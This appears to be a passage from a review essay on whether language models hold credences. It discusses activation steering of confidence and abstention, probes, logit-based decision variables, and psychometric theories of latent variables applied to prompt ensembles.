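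Confidence and abstention could still have a common cause, so the researchers intervened on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took its average internal activations on questions where its confidence was high and subtracted the average on questions where it was low. They then added this vector to the model's activations while it processed new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without any intervention, 66.5% when pushed strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed strongly towards high confidence.

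The researchers' definition of high confidence makes this large effect less conclusive. They took the activations from prompts that offered the option to abstain, and measured confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The vector may therefore partly represent "don't choose option 5". Adding such a vector would reduce abstention even if it were unrelated to the model's credence in its answer.

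They also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, as it should if it compares its confidence with the threshold. But when its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Either GPT-4o abstains more readily than instructed, or the measured confidence is higher than its credence.

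Gemma's abstention depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o rarely made Gemma abstain at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%, and the researchers used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate. The prompt can therefore affect how much confidence influences a model's choices, just as it affects credence readings. If a model fails to abstain under one wording, that is weak evidence that it lacks a credence.

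Temperature scaling also made token probabilities better predictors of GPT-4o's abstention. The share of variation explained, on a measure designed for yes-or-no outcomes, rose from 0.063 to 0.153. The researchers fitted the temperature to right answers, not to the model's choices, so the improvement might mean that recalibration brings the probabilities closer to the model's credence. But GPT-4o's fitted temperature was 4.1, which suggests that its raw probabilities were bunched near 0 and 1, and spreading them out may just have suited the statistical model better.

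### Confidence as readiness to commit

If reported confidence is a credence, it may predict the model's choices better than it predicts whether the model's answers are correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found this pattern in eight models. Each model answered a question and reported its confidence without knowing that another decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know."

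Kumaran measured how well a model's reported confidence separated committed answers from withheld ones, and right answers from wrong ones. Across 46 combinations of model, test and prompt, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. Token probabilities had no such gap. In the four models that did not reason before answering, token probabilities also identified right answers better than reported confidence did.

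Reported confidence would predict commitment better than correctness even if it were only a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right. If the model commits whenever that estimate exceeds 0.7, the estimate predicts commitment perfectly but correctness imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of reported confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

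Kumaran concludes that reported confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. This makes it less useful for judging whether the answer is right, but it doesn't count against reported confidence as a measure of credence. Someone who firmly believes a popular misconception will report high confidence in it and act on it, and both the report and the action will be poor guides to the truth.

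Readiness to commit depends on caution as well as credence. A model might be equally sure of two answers but withhold the one about medicine because a mistake there could do more harm. To separate caution from credence, one could change the penalty for a mistake while keeping the question fixed. The credence should stay the same while the choice changes, which is roughly what Smolin and Wilder's bets tested. Part of the gap may also come from the format. Reporting confidence and deciding whether to commit both require the model to assess an answer it has already given, whereas token probabilities come from choosing the answer.

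The experiments on activations avoid one weakness of the earlier study. Kumaran took activations from Gemma 4 31B just after it answered, before any mention of abstaining. A probe trained on these activations predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe trained to predict whether the answer was right. Kumaran also built a vector from differences in reported confidence and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Pushing the model towards low confidence along this vector made it abstain more often. Pushing it the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. The vector can't simply encode the option to abstain, because the prompts it came from didn't include that option.

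These results support the idea that models use something like confidence, but they make it harder to identify a single credence. In the earlier study, reported confidence and token probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other. If both influence what the model does, the criterion of use doesn't determine which one to call its credence, and a pooled reading based only on token probabilities would miss part of what guides the model's choices.

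### Predicting choices from an averaged reading

Whether averaging over prompts helps predict a model's choices should depend on the wording used when it chooses. Suppose the log-odds for each question are the sum of a value shared across wordings and an effect specific to that question and wording, as in the measurement model, and that these have variances of 1 and 0.5 respectively. The model then commits when the log-odds under the current wording are high enough. The table shows how strongly different readings correlate with those log-odds.

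| Reading used to predict the choice | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One reading, same wording as the choice | 1.00 |
| One reading, different wording | 0.67 |
| Mean of ten readings, all with different wordings | 0.80 |

Confidence measured with a single prompt best predicts a model's choice when the choice is posed in the same wording, because the measurement includes the effect of that wording. Confidence averaged over several prompts is better for predicting choices under new wordings. This second case is more interesting, since a credence should guide behaviour beyond the prompt used to measure it. A fair test would therefore measure confidence with one set of prompts and observe choices with another.

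GPT-4o's confidence on a single run predicted abstention much better than a score averaged over 20 runs with the options in different orders. That score was the share of runs in which GPT-4o was right, not its average confidence, so a model that was confidently wrong in all 20 runs would score zero and still have no reason to abstain. The result therefore doesn't show whether averaged confidence would predict abstention better or worse than confidence on a single run.

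Even if averaged readings predicted choices better under new wordings, the value the wordings share might reflect how obscure the question looks rather than a credence in a particular answer. Comparing claims about the same names would help rule this out, because those claims would be about equally obscure.

### Answer logits as a decision variable

In two-option tasks, the difference between the answers' logits behaves much like the evidence on which an ideal decision-maker would base its confidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, borrowed their test from experiments on animals. An ideal observer receives a noisy measurement

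d = Δ + ε

where Δ is the strength of the evidence and ε is noise. It chooses the first answer if d is positive and the second if d is negative, and is more confident the further d is from zero.

This predicts that, as the evidence gets stronger, the observer becomes more confident when it is right but less confident when it is wrong. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, increasing Δ from 0.5 to 2 raises the average distance of d from zero from 1.01 to 2.06 on right answers, but lowers it from 0.64 to 0.37 on wrong ones. When the evidence is strong, only an unusually large error can push d to the wrong side of zero, and such an error rarely pushes d far past zero. The test requires knowing the correct answers to sort trials into right and wrong, but a model can show the pattern without being accurate or well calibrated overall.

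The researchers asked four models to compare images by contrast, size or shape. A language model gives the same logits each time it processes the same image, so they created noise by changing irrelevant details such as the exact position of the shapes. The predicted pattern appeared in every combination of model and task that they analysed except one, where confidence on wrong answers stayed flat. It also appeared when two of the models judged which of two cities had more people, although one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, was right only 61.8% of the time.

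These results complicate the case for averaging. Among images with equally strong evidence, the model was still right more often when the logit difference was larger, so the variation caused by irrelevant details was part of the decision itself. Averaging over several versions of an image would hide how confident the model was about the one it was shown. The same might be true of paraphrases. A credence measured under one wording may accurately reflect the model's state while answering that wording, even if the average better reflects what it would say in general.

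The logit difference also predicted when Qwen would abstain from the contrast task. The researchers told it to abstain unless it thought its answer was at least 60% likely to be right, and it abstained on 87.7% of trials. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time, so it chose well. But on the trials where it abstained, its original answers were right 91.2% of the time, far above the threshold. Either its credences were much too low or it didn't follow the threshold. The logits can therefore be used to rank the model's answers by how sure it is of them, but not to measure its credence in each one.

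The test works best when the researcher knows what counts as stronger evidence. For questions about complex scenes, the team blurred the images to make the questions harder. The logit difference still helped predict which answers were right, but confidence on wrong answers stayed flat or rose as the images got clearer. The researchers consider this inconclusive, because blurring removes information without favouring either answer. Even in the simple tasks, they can't tell whether the logit difference represents the probability of being right or only the raw strength of the evidence. Separating the two would require varying the reliability of the evidence independently of its strength.

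### Probes for all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria together by training linear probes on models' activations. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence that they meet the use criterion. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked consistently across subjects. Coherence was only moderate.

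The result on use is the most relevant to credence because it connects a representation of truth to the model's behavior. The result on uniformity is weaker evidence of one underlying belief state, because a probe trained on many subjects might find a direction that works for all of them by combining several separate signals. The moderate coherence matters most for prompt ensembles, since Herrmann and Levinstein include stability across wordings in coherence. If the representation that guides the model changes with the wording, averaging can estimate its typical value, but the model may act on a different value for each wording.

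## Realist and instrumentalist readings of the latent quantity

Even if a language model's readings under many prompts fit a one-factor model perfectly, the factor may not be a belief. Realists want an internal state that causes the readings. Interpretivists are satisfied if ascribing a belief to the language model predicts what it does, and instrumentalists ask only whether the number is useful. A better score from averaging across prompts is enough for instrumentalists, but interpretivists need evidence about the language model's choices, and realists need evidence about its internal workings.

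### True scores exist by definition

Classical test theory, the most widely used theory of psychological measurement, defines the quantity it estimates in a way that guarantees its existence. A person's true score on a test is the expected value of their observed score X, and the error is whatever is left over:

t = E(X), e = X − t

In classical test theory, the errors average zero by definition, because the true score is defined as the mean. Astronomers who average several measurements of a planet's position also rely on errors that average zero, but they are making an assumption that a misaligned telescope would make false.

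In classical test theory, a person's true score is the expected value of their score over repeated measurements, but people remember their earlier answers, so the repetitions would not be independent. Lord and Novick, who gave the theory its standard form in 1968, therefore borrowed a thought experiment in which someone repeatedly asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, erasing his memory of the question each time. His true score is the proportion of favourable answers.

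Herrmann and Levinstein point out that each new conversation with a language model starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts, so we can routinely do with a model what is impossible with Mr Brown. If we score "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, and one *Fight Club* prompt gives "Yes" a probability of 0.62, the model's true score on that prompt is 0.62. If we instead pick one of the four prompts at random each time, the model's true score is 0.76.

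A true score still need not be an attribute of the person tested. Suppose a diagnostic test detects a disease in 80% of the patients who have it and wrongly reports it in 30% of those who don't. A patient with the disease has a true score of 0.8 and a patient without it has a true score of 0.3, although each patient either has the disease or doesn't. Repeating the test would only give more precise estimates of these scores.

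Every procedure, however arbitrary, has a true score, which is the expected value of its result. Even the probability of "Yes" multiplied by the number of letters in the question has one. The "true" response distribution of Cox and colleagues, which averages over all wordings of a question, exists in the same sense. The claim that averaging over prompts cancels the errors is true by definition if the target is the mean reading, but it is an assumption that could be wrong if the target is the model's credence.

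### Why measurement models presuppose realism

A latent variable is supposed to be more than an expected score, because it explains why several measurements vary together. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) compares three views of what such a variable is. Realists hold that it exists whether or not anybody measures it. Constructivists regard it as a construction of the human mind that need not exist apart from the measurements. Operationalists say it is only the score the procedure produces, usually a weighted sum.

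The standard latent variable models arguably make sense only on the realist view. Operationalism ties each variable to one procedure, so the average of prompts 1 and 2 would measure one thing and the average of prompts 2 and 3 another. An operationalist then can't ask whether all three prompts measure the same thing, which is what a one-factor model is meant to test.

Their argument against constructivism is that estimates can be wrong. If the estimated latent value is higher for the *Fight Club* question than for a question about another film, the statistical theory gives a probability that this order is mistaken. The order can be mistaken only if a correct order exists.

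A constructivist could reply that a statistical model doesn't have to be true, as long as it fits the data. Borsboom and colleagues answer that very different models can fit equally well. For example, a model with one latent variable and a model with two correlated ones may predict exactly the same covariances. If "true" just means "fits", assuming the first model is the same as assuming the second, so one could assume that there is only one latent variable and still estimate the correlation between two.

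These arguments concern what researchers commit to when they use the models, and they aren't evidence that the commitment is correct. Borsboom and colleagues claim only that realism is the natural interpretation, not the only possible one. They also stress that a good fit doesn't establish that the latent variable exists, or what form it takes if it does.

Means and covariances can't show whether a latent quantity is continuous or categorical, which matters for credences. A model with one continuous factor predicts the same means and covariances as one with two classes. Similarly, the well-known five personality factors could equally be six personality types. Suppose four prompts have loadings of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The covariances are the same whether the latent values vary continuously with a variance of 1, or are +1 for half of the statements and −1 for the other half. In the second case,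 the language model might simply accept some statements and reject the rest, with no degrees of belief. To tell the cases apart, one would have to look at the whole distribution of readings, for example to see whether they form two clusters.

### From differences between questions to a single answer

Models of this kind describe differences between people, and Borsboom and colleagues argue that we can learn almost nothing from them about what happens inside one person. In their example, Einstein completes the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 by reading the numbers, remembering how addition works, trying out some rules and writing 13. General intelligence helps explain why he scores higher than other people, but it isn't a step in this process.

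A statistical model can also fit the differences between individuals well without describing the structure within each one. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by Molenaar and others in which some individuals followed a one-factor model, others a two-factor model, and so on. When the researchers compared the individuals at a single point in time, a model with one or two factors had an excellent fit, although most individuals had a different structure.

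Weinberger objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within the person. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models.

In the measurement model for prompts, questions take the place of people. A good fit shows that the questions differ along one dimension, but not how the network answers any one of them. One factor could describe the readings even if the network recalled the director of *Fight Club*, worked out the director of a second film from other facts, and guessed the director of a third from how familiar the name looked.

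Borsboom and colleagues contrast intelligence with height, which works the same way within and between people. Giving Einstein platform shoes has the same effect on whether he can reach the top shelf as replacing him with a taller person. To run a comparable check on a language model, one could train it on new evidence for a single claim and measure how much the log-odds change under each prompt. If two prompts have loadings of 2 and 0.5, a rise of 1 under the first should come with a rise of 0.25 under the second. If the log-odds changed in some other proportion, the dimension that separates the questions would not be the one along which the model changes in response to evidence.

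### Causes, composites and networks

In a reflective model, the attribute causes the measurements. For example, dominant people are more likely to agree that they would make good military leaders, and becoming more dominant would change their answers. In a formative model, the measurements make up the attribute. Socioeconomic status is an index of income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status rather than the other way round.

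If prompts are reflective indicators, a single state of the language model causes the readings under all of them, and averaging the readings estimates that state. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid if the attribute being measured exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Of the two models, only the reflective one makes the ensemble a measure of credence in this sense.

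If prompts are formative indicators, the average of 0.76 summarises how the model responds to four wordings, much as a cost-of-living index summarises prices. The readings don't have to agree, and there is no hidden value for the average to estimate. But replacing a prompt changes the quantity being measured.

In *Deconstructing the construct*, Schmittmann, Cramer and colleagues propose a third possibility, in which an attribute is a system of variables that affect one another. For example, poor sleep causes fatigue, fatigue causes low mood, and low mood makes it harder to sleep. "Depression" is a name for the whole system. *Psychological Network of Stress, Coping and Social Support in an Aboriginal Population* describes how the same idea can explain correlations between mental abilities without positing a general factor of intelligence. Psychologists still debate how much the approach adds,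 as Chambon, Dalege and colleagues (2026) note in *Network psychometrics in practice*.

Each prompt is a separate run, so one reading can't directly affect another. But training the model to predict one wording better also changes its probabilities under other wordings that use the same weights. The readings could therefore agree because the prompts share weights, even if no single state produces them all.

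Shared machinery can look exactly like a common cause. Suppose there are six independent components inside the network, each with a variance of 1 across questions, and each affects the log-odds under a different pair of the four prompts. Every prompt then depends on three components:

x_1 = c_12 + c_13 + c_14, x_2 = c_12 + c_23 + c_24

and similarly for the other two. Any two prompts share exactly one component, so every covariance is 1. A one-factor model with all loadings equal to 1 fits these covariances perfectly, yet no component affects more than two prompts.

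| | Reflective | Formative | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the readings agree | One state causes them | They need not agree | The prompts share machinery |
| What the average is | An estimate of the state | The index itself | A summary of the system |
| Effect of dropping a prompt | A less precise estimate | A different index | Part of the system left out |
| Effect of altering one internal cause | All readings change | No particular prediction | Some readings change |

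Brauer, Day and Graham, in *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, warn that a construct may be only a label for correlated phenomena with no unified cause, and that real entities, composites and fictions can all produce comparable data. Adding more paraphrases of the same kind would therefore not show which description of a prompt ensemble is right, but intervening on the network might.

### Realism about model credences

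Keeling and Street argue that what researchers say about models' credences should be read literally. Reading "the model is 90% confident" as shorthand for a token probability doesn't work, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about films, medicine and other subjects as well as in which token comes next. Researchers also support these attributions with measurements, which suggests that they think there is a fact to measure.

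The literal interpretation makes attributions of credence to a model easier to refute. If models have no credences, every such attribution is false, however well the estimates predict which answers are correct.

Keeling and Street take a language model's credences to be mental states of the same kind as human credences, which combine with desires to explain behaviour. This reading requires that a computer can have such states, but not that the model is conscious. A computer could have them if a state counts as a credence because of its role in a system's computations.

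The best argument for such credences is that they would explain what models can do. Keeling and Street discuss a model that moves through a simulated environment with text commands and then describes the layout. A natural explanation is that the model has degrees of confidence about where things are. They reply that patterns in language might be enough to produce the same performance, so this explanation is possible but has not been shown to be the best.

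Training a model to predict text doesn't rule out its having beliefs about the world, although sceptics sometimes argue that it does. Herrmann and Levinstein compare such training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction and still produced creatures that track the truth, at least in some domains. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. The comparison removes this objection, but it isn't evidence that any particular model has beliefs.

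For Keeling and Street, even good evidence that a language model has beliefs would not establish that it has credences, because a credence also needs a degree. A network could internally mark statements as true or false without assigning them a degree of confidence. The covariances between prompts can't rule this out, because dividing the statements into two classes fits them as well as a continuous factor does.

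Prompt ensembling can supply at most half of the experiment a realist needs. A researcher could estimate the value that many readings share, look for an internal state that predicts it, and alter that state. If the state is the model's credence, altering it should shift the readings together under wordings that were not used to find it, and should change the model's choices accordingly. A better Brier score is not evidence about the internal state, though the work of Kumaran and colleagues on abstention provides some evidence about choices.

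### Instrumentalism

Instrumentalists can accept nearly everything sceptics say about credences and still average a model's probabilities across prompts. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer wants a probability that matches how often such answers are right. If 0.76 is closer to that frequency than 0.62, it doesn't matter whether either number corresponds to anything inside the model.

An instrumentalist needs evidence that prompt ensembling improves results on new questions enough to justify the extra prompts. By this standard, it is modestly successful and sometimes a poor choice. For text-davinci-003, averaging across paraphrases improved the Brier score, but fitting a single temperature improved it more and required no paraphrases.

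Borsboom and colleagues object that instrumentalists have no principled way to choose the weights, because if a latent variable is just a convenient summary, no set of weights is more correct than another. This objection is weaker for forecasting than for psychological testing, because a forecaster with labelled questions can choose the weights that give the best score. Without labels, however, an instrumentalist has little reason to prefer equal weights except that they are simple.

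An instrumentalist can accept any explanation of a tool's success that doesn't mention credences, such as that averaging pulls overconfident readings towards the middle. This is a reply to the familiar complaint that instrumentalism can't explain why a successful tool works.

Instrumentalism seems least adequate for judging whether a model is honest, because that requires knowing what the model believes. An instrumentalist could answer that ascribing beliefs is useful here too, because it helps predict what the model will do when the stakes or the audience change, a position close to interpretivism.

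### Interpretivism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as having them. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than listing every item would. On this view, a belief is something like a centre of gravity. Statements about an object's centre of gravity are true or false, and engineers rely on them, even though nobody will find it by taking the object apart.

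This makes agreement between prompts directly relevant. Suppose ten prompts and 1,000 questions produce 10,000 readings. The measurement model describes them with 1,000 latent values, ten offsets and ten loadings, plus an error for each reading. At ten bits each, the first 1,020 numbers take 10,200 bits to record. If the errors are only a quarter as spread out as the original log-odds, each error takes two bits fewer to record than the full reading. That saves 20,000 bits, so the pattern makes the description shorter. If the errors are 70% as spread out, the saving is only about 5,000 bits, and listing the readings would be shorter.

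A belief should predict what the model does with the claim as well as compress the readings. Smolin and Wilder found that one latent value per case predicted decisions in framings they had left out, which is the kind of evidence an interpretivist wants. Their results support ascribing credences to the most capable models they tested much more than to the weaker ones. Choices can also help settle how high a credence is, which agreement between readings leaves open. An interpretivist would pick the level that best predicts which bets the model accepts, allowing for the model's caution.

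Interpretivism is attractive mainly because it matches how people ascribe beliefs to each other. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that explaining people by their beliefs and desires worked well long before anybody could look inside a brain. But they recommend looking inside language models, because a model's behaviour is almost entirely text and it is unclear whether the model has preferences. The first reason is weaker for models that use tools and carry out long tasks.

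A critic can object that other patterns, such as how obscure each question looks, may compress the data as well as credences do. An interpretivist can reply that credences predict more. For example, they imply that a model's confidence in different candidates for the director of a film should add up to no more than one, and obscurity doesn't imply this. If two interpretations predicted everything equally well, Dennett would accept that no further fact makes one of them correct. Realists find this hard to believe about their own opinions, and it is also hard to accept for anyone who wants to know whether a model is lying.

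Interpretivists and realists could still disagree about whether the ensemble had measured a belief in the six-component network, even after disabling components one at a time had shown them both how the network works. Suppose the model's choice depends on the sum of the six components. Adding the log-odds under the four prompts counts each component twice, so their average is exactly half the sum that determines the choice, and it predicts the choice perfectly. The log-odds under a single prompt correlate with that sum at only about 0.71. An interpretivist would say that averaging had revealed the model's credence. A realist could agree that the sum is a credence if the network computes it when choosing, but would deny that it caused the readings, because each reading came from only three of the components.
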